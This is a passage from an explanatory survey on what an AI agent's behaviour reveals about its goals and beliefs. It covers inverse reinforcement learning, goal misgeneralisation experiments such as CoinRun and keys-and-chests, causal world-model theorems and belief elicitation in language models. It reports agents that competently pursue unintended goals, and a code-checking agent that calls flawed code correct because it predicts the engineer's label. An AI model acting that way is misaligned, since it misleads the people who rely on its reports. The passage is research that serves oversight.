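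Skalse and colleagues prove a general version. For any true reward and any change in how actions lead to outcomes, one can assign any value to each action in each state where its effects changed. Some reward will then fit the original behaviour exactly and give those actions the assigned values in the new environment. The proof requires that rewards can depend on where an action leads, and it shows only that such rewards exist, not that they are likely. An observer who assumes that the robot values each floor regardless of how it gets there can rule out many of these rewards by watching it use the stairs.

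States that the agent never visits cause a similar problem. If the robot never enters the basement, an observer learns very little about what it would do there, only that the basement is not attractive enough for it to enter.

### Choosing the environments

Amin and Singh's remedy is to watch the same agent in several environments that the observer chooses. In their example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to a square x. It may value only x, or it may also value another square, y, but less. A second maze shows that y has some value. In a third, the agent goes to y when y is at most 4 steps away and x is at least 11. If the agent stays at whichever square it reaches and discounts rewards by a factor of 0.8 per step, preferring y at 4 steps to x at 11 means that y is worth at least 0.8⁷, or about 21%, of x.

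An observer who can design the environments freely can recover the whole reward function except for its zero point and unit. The observer first pairs up the states and has the agent choose between the two in each pair. One environment can test all the pairs at once, which halves the number of candidates for the best state. Repeating this finds the best state, and a similar search finds the worst. Then, in each remaining state, the agent chooses between staying there and a gamble that leads to the best state with probability q and to the worst otherwise. The value of q at which the agent is indifferent is the state's reward on a scale from 0 to 1. The observer can search for this value in all the states at once, halving the range of possible values for each state with every new environment. For 100 states and a precision of 0.01, the procedure takes about 20 environments.

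Real experimenters have less freedom, so Amin and Singh also tested a version where they could only build walls in a 10-by-10 grid. One square was worth 10 to the agent, five were worth 1, and the rest were worth nothing. After they observed the agent in a single maze, their estimate for at least one square was off by more than 5, even with the best combination of maze and settings. They then chose each new maze to rule out as many of the remaining possible rewards as they could, and found this effective for identifying the true ones. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) also uses several tasks, and notes that most earlier work aimed to mimic behaviour in the environments observed rather than to generalise to new tasks.

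Software is easier to test in many environments than mice or people are, because developers can copy it. But Amin and Singh assume that the agent acts optimally in every environment. A trained agent may get lost in an unfamiliar maze, and an observer who assumed it was acting optimally would mistake its errors for preferences.

### Goal or mistake?

Suppose the robot takes a 60-metre route to parcels when a 40-metre one exists. It may value only reaching parcels and plan badly, or it may plan well and also value passing the windows on the longer route. Better planning software would make the robot switch to the shorter route in the first case but not in the second.

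*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes an agent by a reward function R and a *planner* p, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the agent's skill, biases and errors. The observer sees only the policy π = p(R). For every policy and every reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy, so behaviour can't rule out any goal without assumptions about the planner. Watching the agent in more environments doesn't necessarily help, because the extra behaviour could also come from a different mixture of goals and errors.

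Scientists often choose between explanations that fit equally well by taking the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation, and argue that this favours absurd answers. They give three:

- The agent wants nothing, and its planner produces π whatever the reward.
- The agent gets a reward of 1 for each action that π prescribes, and its planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
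- The agent gets a reward of −1 for each of those actions, and its planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

A program that specifies a compatible planner and reward can also produce π by applying the planner to the reward, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than π. Each absurd pair is close to this minimum because it needs only a short addition to a program for π. Armstrong and Mindermann expect a sensible account of a person to be longer, because it must also specify which parts of the behaviour are errors. Reversing the signs of both a sensible reward and its planner gives a pair of about the same length with the opposite goal.

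One good reply to the claim that the sensible account is longer is that the shortest program for a policy may itself work by applying a realistic planner to a realistic goal. The absurd pairs would then contain the sensible one and at best be equally short. Another reply is that the same argument would rule out simplicity as a guide in physics, where it is still useful, because a physicist could also "explain" the universe with empty laws and a complete list of events. Neither reply shows that the simplest description of an agent has to mention a planner and a reward.

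The result is also less damaging for prediction than for Armstrong and Mindermann's purpose, which is to find out what people want so that machines can help them. A machine that mistakes someone's goal for its opposite will do harm. But an agent that wants parcels and plans well acts the same way in every building as one that hates parcels and always does the opposite of what would serve its goal, so someone who only wants to predict behaviour doesn't need to tell them apart. The ambiguity that matters for prediction is between explanations that imply the same behaviour in training but different behaviour elsewhere, like the two explanations of the 60-metre route.

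Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need assumptions to infer an agent's goal, and that they cannot get these assumptions from its behaviour. People evidently share some of them, since they often agree about when someone is being irrational. Observers of a trained agent can support such assumptions with separate tests of its skill or with knowledge of how the developers built its planner. If they assume that the agent's only mistakes are random, a systematic mistake will look like a preference.

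### Defining goal misgeneralisation

Goal misgeneralisation is the competent pursuit of an unintended goal in a new environment, and researchers have proposed several more precise definitions. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) require that the agent earn little of the intended reward in the new environment and that the agent-or-device comparison still classify its behaviour as an agent's. They tested this definition on computer-generated paths through a grid. The comparison gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path to the goal's old location came from an agent, but only 0.07 for a system that wandered randomly until it met a path it had memorised.

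Shah and colleagues add that the agent must still be capable of achieving the intended goal. A robot that heads for green doors and can no longer cross bridges might meet the first definition but not theirs. They count an agent as capable of a task if a little more tuning would make it do the task well, and they admit that this criterion is provisional.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, give a stricter definition, using a causal model of the environment. They call an agent *robustly capable* for a utility function on a set of distributions if its policy is optimal for that function on each of them. An agent then misgeneralises if

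1. it is robustly capable for the training objective U on the training distributions, and
2. on new distributions it is robustly capable for another utility function Ũ, while its policies there are very poor by the standard of U.

*Goal-environment ambiguity* makes this possible. Training is ambiguous between U and Ũ if both have the same set of optimal policies on every training distribution. This condition is stronger than training compatibility. For example, a utility function that gives every outcome the same value is always training-compatible, but it is not ambiguous with "deliver parcels", because it also makes never delivering anything optimal.

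The paper's Lemma 1 assumes that training is ambiguous between U and Ũ, meaning that the two have the same optimal policies on the training distributions. It also assumes that on some other distribution every policy that is optimal for Ũ is very poor for U, and that the training procedure might produce any agent that is robustly capable in training. It follows that training might produce an agent that misgeneralises. One example is an agent that is optimal for Ũ everywhere. Its policies on the training distributions are also optimal for U, so it is one of the agents that training might produce. On the other distribution it continues to pursue Ũ, with very poor results for U.

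The lemma follows almost directly from its assumptions, mainly the one about the training procedure. Actual procedures favour some solutions over others, so they may reliably select the intended goal even though the wrong goal would have scored just as well. The lemma shows that scores alone cannot guarantee this, but it does not give the probability that training selects the wrong goal.

Friedl and colleagues give the example of an agent that learns to say whether computer code is correct. A human engineer supplies the labels, and every label in training is right. The agent's behaviour in training therefore fits two goals equally well: saying whether the code is correct, and saying what the engineer would say. Later the agent receives code with a flaw too subtle for the engineer to notice. An agent with the first goal answers "incorrect", while one with the second answers "correct", even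 if it has found the flaw.

If the engineer sometimes mislabels training data in a way the agent can learn to predict, the agent gets the most reward by repeating the errors. Friedl and colleagues prove that, under some conditions on the environment, every robustly capable agent trained on such labels answers as the engineer would. Perfect labels make an honest agent possible but do not guarantee one. These results apply to training that judges an agent only by its behaviour, not to methods that examine its internal workings.

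### CoinRun

The first experiments on goal misgeneralisation date from 2021 and 2022. Langosco and colleagues used CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 for reaching the coin. The researchers trained agents on 100,000 generated levels with the coin always at the right-hand end, then tested them on levels where it was placed randomly. The agents still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

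The 100,000 training levels varied a great deal, but the coin was always at the end, so "get the coin" and "go to the end" led to the same behaviour. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels, goal misgeneralisation fell greatly, and larger shares reduced it further. When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment, agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find it wherever it was placed.

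A little variety in training is not always enough to teach an agent the intended goal. In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in the top right corner, and it went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. They then varied the cheese's position within larger and larger regions around the corner. The agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large, even though this no longer worked perfectly in training.

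An agent that ignores the coin could still have several goals, including moving right and reaching the wall at the end of the level. To distinguish between these two, the team made the wall permeable. In all 114 runs in which the agent reached the wall, it kept going through it, which fits the goal of moving right. Training had also produced a second network, the critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. Its estimates were highest just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. An observer who had inferred the agent's goal from the critic would have wrongly predicted that the agent would stop at the wall.

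*CoinRun* (2023), a later paper named after the game, describes an agent that kept learning in levels where the coin was not at the end. It received no information about rewards in those levels, yet it went on to pursue the coin. Such levels show an agent that the coin and the end of the level can be in different places, but not which of them earns the reward, so the learning method must give the agent some other reason to prefer the coin.

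### Keys and chests

In CoinRun, the unintended goal agreed perfectly with the intended one in training. Langosco and colleagues also built a maze game in which the two goals agreed less closely. The agent opens chests with keys, each key works once, and only opening a chest earns a reward. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so keys were scarce and collecting every one was a good strategy. Test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. Occasionally it spent the rest of the run trying to pick up the keys shown in its on-screen inventory.

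Langosco and colleagues describe the goal of their keys-and-chests agent as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) models the unintended goal as a reward for both keys and chests. In most mazes with 3 keys and 10 chests, an agent with this goal acts almost as well as one that values only chests. With 10 keys and 3 chests, it makes long detours to collect keys. Training can therefore leave an unintended goal in place if pursuing it earns only slightly less reward than pursuing the intended one.

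### Monsters and bad guides

Shah and colleagues designed many of their examples to produce goal misgeneralisation, so those examples show that it can happen but not how often. In one, an agent on a grid gains 1 reward for each apple it collects and loses 1 whenever a monster catches it. It can also pick up shields, each of which destroys one monster. The team trained some agents on 25-step runs, in which monsters were almost always present, then tested them on 200-step runs. In the longer runs, these agents often destroyed all the monsters, which made shields useless. They still collected more shields and fewer apples than agents trained on 200-step runs. Agents trained on 100-step runs, which included time without monsters, behaved almost identically to the 200-step agents.

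The agents' own success put them in an unfamiliar situation, without anyone changing the environment. Their behaviour fell between the two obvious goals, always preferring shields and preferring them only when monsters were around, so an observer who assumed either goal would have been partly wrong.

The other case arose by accident, in an agent built by a different team. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed from run to run, gaining reward for each correct visit and losing some for each wrong one. In training, a partner that knew the order often accompanied it, and the agent learned to follow. Shah and colleagues replaced the partner with one that always went to the wrong sphere. The agent kept following and did far worse than an agent moving at random, even though its observations included the rewards it was losing. When they instead flipped the agent's view upside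 down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. Both changes caused failure, but an observer who had assumed the goal "follow the partner" could have predicted where the agent would go only when the partner was misleading it.

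## How much does behaviour reveal about the agent's beliefs?

An observer who knows what an agent wants can find out what it believes by changing the stakes until its choice changes. Suppose the delivery robot loses 10 if the footbridge collapses and gains R if it gets across. It should cross when Rp is greater than 10(1 − p), where p is the probability it gives to the bridge holding. If it crosses only when R is above 2.5, then 2.5p = 10(1 − p), so p is 0.8.

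Researchers use similar choices to study language models. One kind of question in *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) offers a choice between 100 for certain and 100/p\* if some event happens. If p\* is 0.25, the gamble pays 400. A model that maximises expected payoff should gamble only if it gives the event a probability above p\*, so each answer shows whether its probability is above or below p\*.

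The observer can also keep the stakes fixed and change the environment. This can reveal what the agent believes about causes as well as how likely it thinks an event is.

### Two treatments

Levine illustrates this with an agent that chooses between two treatments. In a more detailed version, each patient has either infection A or infection B, and a medical AI can't tell which. Drug A cures only infection A, and drug B cures only infection B. A cure is worth 1 and a failure 0. The tester wants to know the probability p that the AI assigns to infection A when nobody is vaccinated.

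The tester tells the AI that the hospital has stopped vaccinating, and the AI prescribes drug A, so its probability p that drug A will work is above one half. The tester then says that the patient comes from this hospital with probability q, and otherwise from a ward where everyone has infection B. The AI should now expect drug A to work with probability qp and drug B with probability 1 − qp, so it should switch to drug B when qp falls below 1/2. If it switches as q falls below 5/7, then p = 0.7.

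Next, the tester says that the hospital vaccinates everyone. The AI now prescribes drug B, so the tester mixes in a ward where everyone has infection A. If the AI switches to drug A when q falls below 5/9, then q(1 − p) = 1/2 at q = 5/9, so p = 0.1. The hospital set the vaccination status from outside in both cases, so the difference between 0.7 and 0.1 shows that the AI treats vaccination as a cause of which infection a patient gets.

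The two probabilities come from an example in *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025). The method works only if the AI believes what the tester tells it about the patients.

### Agents that cope with many changes

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) turns this method into a theorem. An agent's *regret* in an environment is how far its expected utility falls short of the best attainable there. If the agent's regret is at most δ under a wide enough range of interventions, its choices determine an approximate causal model of everything that affects its utility. The model is exact when δ is zero, including which variables cause which, and for small δ the errors in its probabilities grow in proportion to δ.

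The theorem has several assumptions:

- The observer knows the agent's utility function and which variables make up the environment.
- The agent knows which intervention is in force.
- The interventions cover every variable. Each one replaces a variable's value with a function of that value, for example by fixing it or flipping it, or hides some of the agent's observations. The tester can also choose between interventions at random, as with the two wards.
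- No single policy is best whatever the environment's probabilities are. Otherwise an agent could do well everywhere without knowing anything about them.
- The agent's decision does not change the other variables that determine its utility. Prescribing a drug meets this condition because it doesn't change which infection the patient had.

Even then, the theorem holds only for "almost all" environments. The exceptions depend on exact coincidences. For example, a variable might change an outcome's spread but not its average, and so have no effect on expected utility.

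The proof repeats the switching method many times, starting with the variables that affect utility directly, then moving to their causes, and so on. *Summary of robust agents learn causal world model* gives the intuition that an agent can keep its utility under control despite disturbances anywhere in the chain of causes only if it takes the whole chain into account. To test whether one variable directly causes another, the tester holds all other variables fixed and checks whether changing the first alters the probabilities of the second. Although the medical AI only chooses a drug, its choices can reveal how variables it never observes affect one another.

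The regret bound limits the precision of the result. When the hospital has stopped vaccinating, drug A's expected utility exceeds drug B's by 1.4q − 1. An AI with a regret of up to 0.05 may therefore prescribe either drug when q is between about 0.68 and 0.75. The tester can then infer from its switching point only that p is between 0.67 and 0.74. If vaccination changed p by 0.02, the tester could not detect the effect.

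Conversely, Richens and Everitt prove that an agent with an approximately correct causal model has enough information to choose well under these interventions, for any utility function over the same variables. An observer who has recovered the model can therefore work out which actions would serve a different goal.

The theorem's main condition is very demanding if the aim is to predict behaviour in new environments, because an observer who has seen the agent do well under every intervention has already seen it in those environments. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent that copes with fewer changes would still reveal part of the causal model. The theorem is more useful for predicting failure, since it implies that an agent without a good causal model of what affects its utility will do badly under some change. The theorem does not show how a neural network stores the model, or whether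 it stores one in a recognisable form.

### When actions change the surroundings

Most agents' decisions affect their utility partly by changing the environment, which is called mediation. An autonomous car, for instance, affects the traffic it has to drive through. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) prove in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* that agents which adapt to shifts must have learned the causal model in such cases too.

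The algorithm in their shorter paper again works upstream from the utility, using the agent's switching points. When a variable affects utility only through a chain of others, the algorithm uses the probabilities it has already recovered for that chain. This version requires an agent that always chooses optimally and an observer who already knows which variables the decision affects directly. It does not recover the mechanisms of those variables. For the car, it might show how traffic affects journey time but not how changing lanes affects the traffic, which an observer would need to learn another way to predict the car's driving.

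Ceriscioli and Mohan also show that, under some conditions, an observer can recover the full causal model of an environment from just one of the agents that share it, if that agent is robust. The observer can then work out the best policies for the other agents.

### Agents that can pursue many goals

A tester can also change the agent's goals instead of its environment. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that an agent that can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned an accurate model of how its actions change the environment. They assume that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent can see which state it is in and can get from any state to any other, and that the probabilities of each action's outcomes stay the same over time.

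Suppose that a lift takes the delivery robot from the lobby to floor 2 with probability p and to floor 3 otherwise. The tester gives the robot a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways:

- turn left first, then ride the lift from the lobby N times and arrive at floor 2 at most k times, or
- turn right first, then ride the lift from the lobby N times and arrive at floor 2 more than k times.

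The first turn doesn't affect the lift, so it works as a bet on the number of arrivals at floor 2. The extraction algorithm uses these bets to estimate p:

1. Choose a state, an action and an outcome, such as the lobby, taking the lift and floor 2. Also choose the number of tries N.
2. Give the robot the goal with a small k and watch its first move.
3. If it turns right, raise k by one and give it the new goal from the same starting point.
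4. Stop at the first k for which it turns left, and call this number k\*. If it never turns left, set k\* to N.
5. Estimate p as (k\* − 1/2)/N.
6. Repeat for every other combination of state, action and outcome.

If p is 0.3 and N is 10, the chance of at most two arrivals at floor 2 is 38%, and the chance of at most three is 65%. A robot that always takes the better bet therefore first turns left at k = 3, so the tester estimates p as 0.25. With N = 100, the robot first turns left at k = 30, and the estimate is 0.295. The tester needs to see only the robot's first move, so the robot never has to ride the lift. The tester can save more time by halving the range of possible values of k\* with each new goal.

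Two numbers describe the agent's ability. The *goal depth* n is the largest number of subgoals that it can handle in sequence, and N tries need a depth of 2N + 1. The *failure rate* δ limits how far it can fall short: for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. For the slightly simpler estimate p̂ = k\*/N, Richens and colleagues prove that

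|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

With p = 0.3 and 100 tries, the error is at most 0.046 for a perfect agent, 0.065 for an agent with a failure rate of 0.5, and 0.145 for one with a failure rate of 0.9. With 1,000 tries, the limit for the last agent falls to about 0.046. So even an agent that usually fails must have an accurate model if its failure rate stays the same on very long goals.

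The guarantee is weak for rare events. If p is 0.001, the bound for a perfect agent with 100 tries is about 0.003, three times p. The agent could treat the event as impossible and still choose correctly every time. An observer would learn very little about how likely the agent thinks a rare accident is, such as the collapse of a bridge that nearly always holds.

### Why short-sighted agents escape

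Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent which only has to reach a desired state on its next step need not reveal any transition probabilities. It only has to know which action is most likely to get it there. Its choices would also be optimal in a world where every action led to the same states with the same probabilities, whatever those probabilities were, so an observer can't rule out any value between 0 and 1 for a given transition probability.

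An agent with longer-term goals can use its first move to bet on a later event, but a short-sighted agent has only one move, and that move's effects are the ones that matter. The medical AI also made only one decision, but the tester could infer its beliefs by varying a known probability, q, and observing how it responded.

### Testing the extraction

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified algorithm in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained ten agents on each amount of random experience, from 500 to 10,000 steps. The table shows the average error in the recovered transition probabilities.

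| Greatest goal depth used | 500 steps of experience | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

Longer goals reduced the error much more when the agent had more experience. They barely reduced it for agents with 500 steps of experience, presumably because most of the error came from those agents' mistaken beliefs. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about the agents' models. The average error still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, as the theorem would suggest.

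The agents in this experiment chose their actions by planning with an explicit world model, but the extraction algorithm was given only their choices. The experiment therefore shows that the method can recover an existing model, though it doesn't test whether agents trained without an explicit model have one to recover.

### The agent's beliefs or the real environment?

The theorem is about the real transition probabilities. It assumes that the agent succeeds, which it could not do on so many goals if its beliefs were badly wrong. To predict behaviour, the observer needs the agent's own beliefs, including the wrong ones. Richens and colleagues point out that the same algorithm recovers these if the agent's plans are nearly the best by its own world model. In an unfamiliar environment, that assumption is easier to satisfy than the assumption that the agent succeeds, but it is harder to check,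 because the tester would have to compare the agent's plans with a world model that nobody has seen.

Knowing an agent's model of what its actions lead to may also not be enough to predict its behaviour after a distribution shift. Suppose pressing a button sets off an alarm and locks a door in the same step. A robot can plan around this without knowing whether the alarm locks the door or the lock triggers the alarm. If someone disconnects the alarm, the robot needs to know which is true to work out whether the button will still lock the door. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to a new environment takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the old one.

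### Random choices and hidden states

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that choose at random, provided that their failure rate is below one half. An agent that tossed a coin to decide between turning left and right would fail at most half the time if it then played well, but its choices would reveal nothing about the lift.

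Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough. The tester can ask the robot to bet on either r rides in a row to floor 2, which has probability pʳ, or s rides in a row to floor 3, which has probability (1 − p)ˢ. If the robot prefers one ride to floor 2 over four in a row to floor 3, but prefers three in a row to floor 3 over one to floor 2, then p must be between about 0.28 and 0.32. With these goals, the error for an agent that doesn't randomise shrinks in proportion to (log n)/n, which is faster than 1/√n.

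The theorem also holds when the agent can't fully see which state it is in, even if all the states look the same. Cifuentes calls this somewhat counterintuitive and attributes it to what the goals require. After the first move, an agent can do as well as possible by moving at random, because it has unlimited time and will eventually reach the right state. It only has to know which bet is more likely to succeed. If the tester described the goals in terms of what the agent observes, the agent would not need to know the underlying world. The result might also fail if the agent had to hurry.

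The goals in the proof are close to requests for a probability. This weakens the claim that general competence requires a world model, because an agent could be good at delivering parcels, cooking or writing software without being good at long bets about lifts. The same feature helps a tester find out what an agent believes, because the bets work on any agent that understands them and tries to win.

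### Trading beliefs against utilities

In their theorems, Richens and Everitt assume that the observer knows the utility function, and Richens and colleagues assume that the agent pursues whatever goal the tester gives it. If the utility is unknown, different combinations of beliefs and utilities can produce the same behaviour. The table shows two medical AIs choosing between the same drugs as before.

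| | Believed chance of infection A | Value of curing A | Value of curing B | Expected utility of drug A | Expected utility of drug B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First AI | 0.7 | 1 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Second AI | 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

The first AI thinks infection A is more common. The second thinks the infections are equally common but cares more about curing A. Expected utility depends only on the product of probability and utility in each state, so a higher probability can offset a lower utility without changing any choice. Changing the stakes does not help the tester tell the AIs apart either. If the tester doubles the value of curing infection B, the expected utility of drug B rises to 0.6 for both AIs.

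Decision theorists call this problem *state-dependent utility*, meaning that the value of an outcome depends on the state of the world in which it occurs. The statistician Leonard Savage's theorem derives a utility function and probabilities from an agent's choices, but it avoids the problem by assuming that an outcome is worth the same in every state.

The two AIs can act differently in a new environment. Suppose they move to a hospital where 40% of patients have infection A, and both believe this figure. The first AI prescribes drug B, because 0.6 is more than 0.4. The second prescribes drug A, because 0.4 × 1.4 is 0.56 and 0.6 × 0.6 is 0.36.

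In the same case, the tester could try to tell the two AIs apart by giving both a probability and seeing what they do. When the tester mixes in the ward where everyone has infection B, the first AI switches drugs at q = 5/7 and the second at q = 0.6. But an AI with either set of values could switch at either point if it doubts the tester's figures, so the method avoids assuming the AI's utilities only by assuming that it trusts those figures.

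### Asking for the probability

An observer can also ask a language model for the probability directly. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) notes that different losses can explain the same choice under different beliefs. It therefore uses the model's stated probability as a stand-in for its belief when inferring its preferences. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* asks for the probability in a separate conversation that mentions no actions or payoffs, and averages five answers.

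A model may not act on the probabilities it states. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) proposes a way to test this without knowing the model's utility function. Suppose a model says that many patients each have a 30% chance of having a disease, but recommends treatment for only some of them. If the patients it would treat turn out to have the disease more often than the others, its choices reflect information that is missing from its stated probability. The stated probabilities then can't be the beliefs it acted on, whatever its utility function is. Passing the test doesn't prove that a model acted on its stated probabilities.

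The evidence is more encouraging for capable models. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) infers a model's belief about each case from many different responses, then compares the predictive performance of this inferred belief with that of a single stated probability. For the best models, the stated probability alone achieves over 90% of the inferred belief's performance. For weak models, stated probabilities summarise the inferred belief much less well, and the inferred belief is itself less coherently related to their behaviour.

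## When can a choice in a new environment be ruled out?

An agent's choices often fit several world models, but an observer may not need to know which one the agent has. If one action is worse than another under every world model that fits the training record, the observer can predict that the agent won't take the worse action. Bellot and colleagues prove when this is possible for an agent whose goal the observer knows. They measure utility on a scale from 0 to 1.

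They assume that the agent is grounded in its training environment, so for every action d its probabilities match the true ones:

P̂(v | do(d)) = P(v | do(d)), for every combination v of the variables' values.

Any world model that meets this condition is *compatible* with training. Compatible models make the same predictions about what the agent's actions do in the training environment, but they can differ on what happens when something else changes.

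The *preference gap* between two actions d and d\* is the difference in their expected utility in the new environment, by the agent's own world model:

Δ(d, d\*) = EU(d) − EU(d\*).

An observer who doesn't know the agent's model can't calculate the gap, but can calculate the gap's lowest value over all compatible models. If that value is above zero, the agent prefers d to d\* whichever of these models it has, so the observer can rule out d\*. An agent is *weakly predictable* in the new environment if the observer can rule out at least one action, and *strongly predictable* if the observer can rule out all but one. Weak predictability is a useful safety guarantee if the observer can rule out the dangerous action.

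### Two world models with the same training record

In Bellot and colleagues' main example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, here called a tablet and an injection. Each patient's blood pressure, Z, is either 0 or 1. A cure is worth 1 and a failure 0. The AI has learned exactly how well both treatments work on ordinary patients. It then chooses for patients who also take another drug, which sets Z to 1.

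The table shows two world models that the AI might have. In both, patients come in five equally common types, which neither the AI nor the observer can tell apart.

| Patient type | Usual Z | What usually cures them | Model 1: what cures them if Z is set to 1 | Model 2: what cures them if Z is set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Tablet | Tablet | Tablet |
| 2 | 0 | Tablet | Neither | Injection |
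| 3 | 0 | Injection | Tablet | Injection |
| 4 | 1 | Either | Either | Either |
| 5 | 0 | Neither | Tablet | Injection |

Both models fit the training record perfectly. In each, the tablet cures 60% of ordinary patients and the injection cures 40%. But once the second drug sets Z to 1, the tablet cures 80% and the injection 20% under model 1, so an AI with that model would prescribe the tablet. Under model 2, the tablet cures 40% and the injection 80%, so an AI with that model would prescribe the injection.

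The models agree about types 1 and 4, because these patients already had Z = 1 and the second drug changes nothing for them. The other three types never had Z = 1 in training, so no amount of training data can show how the treatments would work on them with Z = 1. The observer can't assume that they would respond like the patients who had Z = 1 naturally, because those patients may also differ in fitness or attitude to health, which could affect how well a treatment works.

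### How common the new condition was in training

The same reasoning gives a general formula. Suppose that a share p of training patients had Z = 1, whichever treatment they received. Among them, the tablet cured a share a and the injection a share b. Setting Z to 1 for everyone makes no difference to these patients, so they contribute pa to the tablet's success rate and pb to the injection's. For the remaining 1 − p, a compatible model can give any result at all. At worst for the tablet, it cures none of them and the injection cures them all:

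- the tablet's expected utility is at least pa
- the injection's expected utility is at most pb + (1 − p)
- the lowest preference gap is pa − pb − (1 − p), which equals p(1 + a − b) − 1.

The observer can therefore rule out the injection only if p(1 + a − b) is greater than 1. This is the simplest case of Theorem 1. A single compatible model can be as bad as possible for the tablet and as good as possible for the injection, so no analysis of the same data could rule out the injection in more cases. The economist Charles Manski published bounds of this kind for treatment effects in 1990, and Bellot and colleagues apply them to an agent's beliefs.

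In the medical example, p is 0.4, a is 1 and b is 0.5. The lowest gap is 0.4 × 1.5 − 1 = −0.4, which is the gap under model 2, so the observer can't rule out the injection. Swapping the treatments gives 0.4 × 0.5 − 1 = −0.8, so the observer can't rule out the tablet either. The observer still learns something from the training record, since without it the gap could be as low as −1.

The method succeeds if p is 0.9, a is 0.9 and b is 0.3. The lowest gap is then 0.9 × 1.6 − 1 = 0.44, so the tablet is the better choice under every compatible model. Since there are only two treatments, the observer can predict that the AI will prescribe the tablet.

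The next table shows how common Z = 1 must have been in training for the observer to rule out the worse treatment.

| Difference in success rates when Z = 1 (a − b) | Share of training patients with Z = 1 must exceed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 67% |
| 0.2 | 83% |
| 0.1 | 91% |
| 0.05 | 95% |

If at most half of the training cases met the new condition, the observer can't rule out anything, even if one treatment always worked in those cases and the other never did. The theorem is therefore most useful when a condition that was already common comes to hold in every case, and least useful when the condition was rare, which is when predictions are most needed.

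For a condition that never occurred in training, p is zero and the lowest gap is −1. This is true of the delivery robot's new building, because the parcel was never behind a red door in the old one. Even an observer who knows that the robot wants parcels can't use the theorem to rule out a trip to the green door. The robot's world model could be right about everything in the old building and still imply that a parcel behind a red door can't be picked up. To predict that the robot will cross the bridge, the observer has to assume something more about the world model, such as that it treats parcels the same way behind any door.

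### Predictions for particular kinds of patient

The full version of Theorem 1 also covers an agent that observes something about each case, called the *context*, before it chooses. Suppose the AI sees whether a patient has a certain symptom. Let q be the share of all training patients who had both Z = 1 and the symptom, and let a and b now be the success rates among them. If p and q are the same under both treatments, the lowest gap for patients with the symptom is

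( q(a − b) − (1 − p) ) / ( q + 1 − p ).

The denominator includes the extra 1 − p because blood pressure might affect the symptom. In the worst case, every patient who did not have Z = 1 in training develops the symptom once the second drug changes their blood pressure. They then join the group the observer is trying to predict, and the training record doesn't show how they will respond.

In the earlier successful case, p was 0.9 and the success rates were 0.9 and 0.3. If half of the patients with Z = 1 had the symptom, q is 0.45 and the lowest gap is 0.31, so the observer can still rule out the injection. If only a tenth had it, q is 0.09 and the lowest gap is −0.24, so the observer can't rule it out. An observer may therefore be able to predict what the AI would prescribe to patients in general, but not to those with a rare symptom.

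Some contexts are easier, such as a patient's age, which a drug can't change. If the observer is sure that the AI's world model reflects this, the simple formula applies within each age group, however small.

### Training in several environments

Theorem 2 covers agents that are grounded in several environments. Suppose a new hospital controls its patients' diet and uses a drug to control their blood pressure. In ordinary training, half of the patients happened to have both the right blood pressure and the right diet. With success rates of 0.9 and 0.3 among these patients, the lowest gap is 0.5 × 1.6 − 1 = −0.2, so the observer can't rule out the injection. But suppose the AI also trained at a hospital that already controlled diet, where 80% of patients had the right blood pressure and the success rates among them were the same. The lowest gap is then 0.8 × 1.6 − 1 = 0.28, and the observer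 can rule out the injection.

The observer can also combine limits from different environments. Suppose one environment shows that the tablet would cure at least 60% of the new patients and the injection at most 70%, while another shows that the tablet would cure at least 40% and the injection at most 50%. Neither environment is enough alone, but together they show that the tablet would cure at least 60% and the injection at most 50%, so the gap is at least 0.1. The limits can be combined because the agent has a single world model, which has to fit both environments.

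Bellot and colleagues prove that such extra environments never make the bound worse, but they help only if they bring the relevant variables closer to the values they will have in the new environment. A hospital that held everyone's blood pressure at 0 would show how the treatments work at that level but would not narrow down what the AI might believe about the other level.

### When nobody knows exactly what will change

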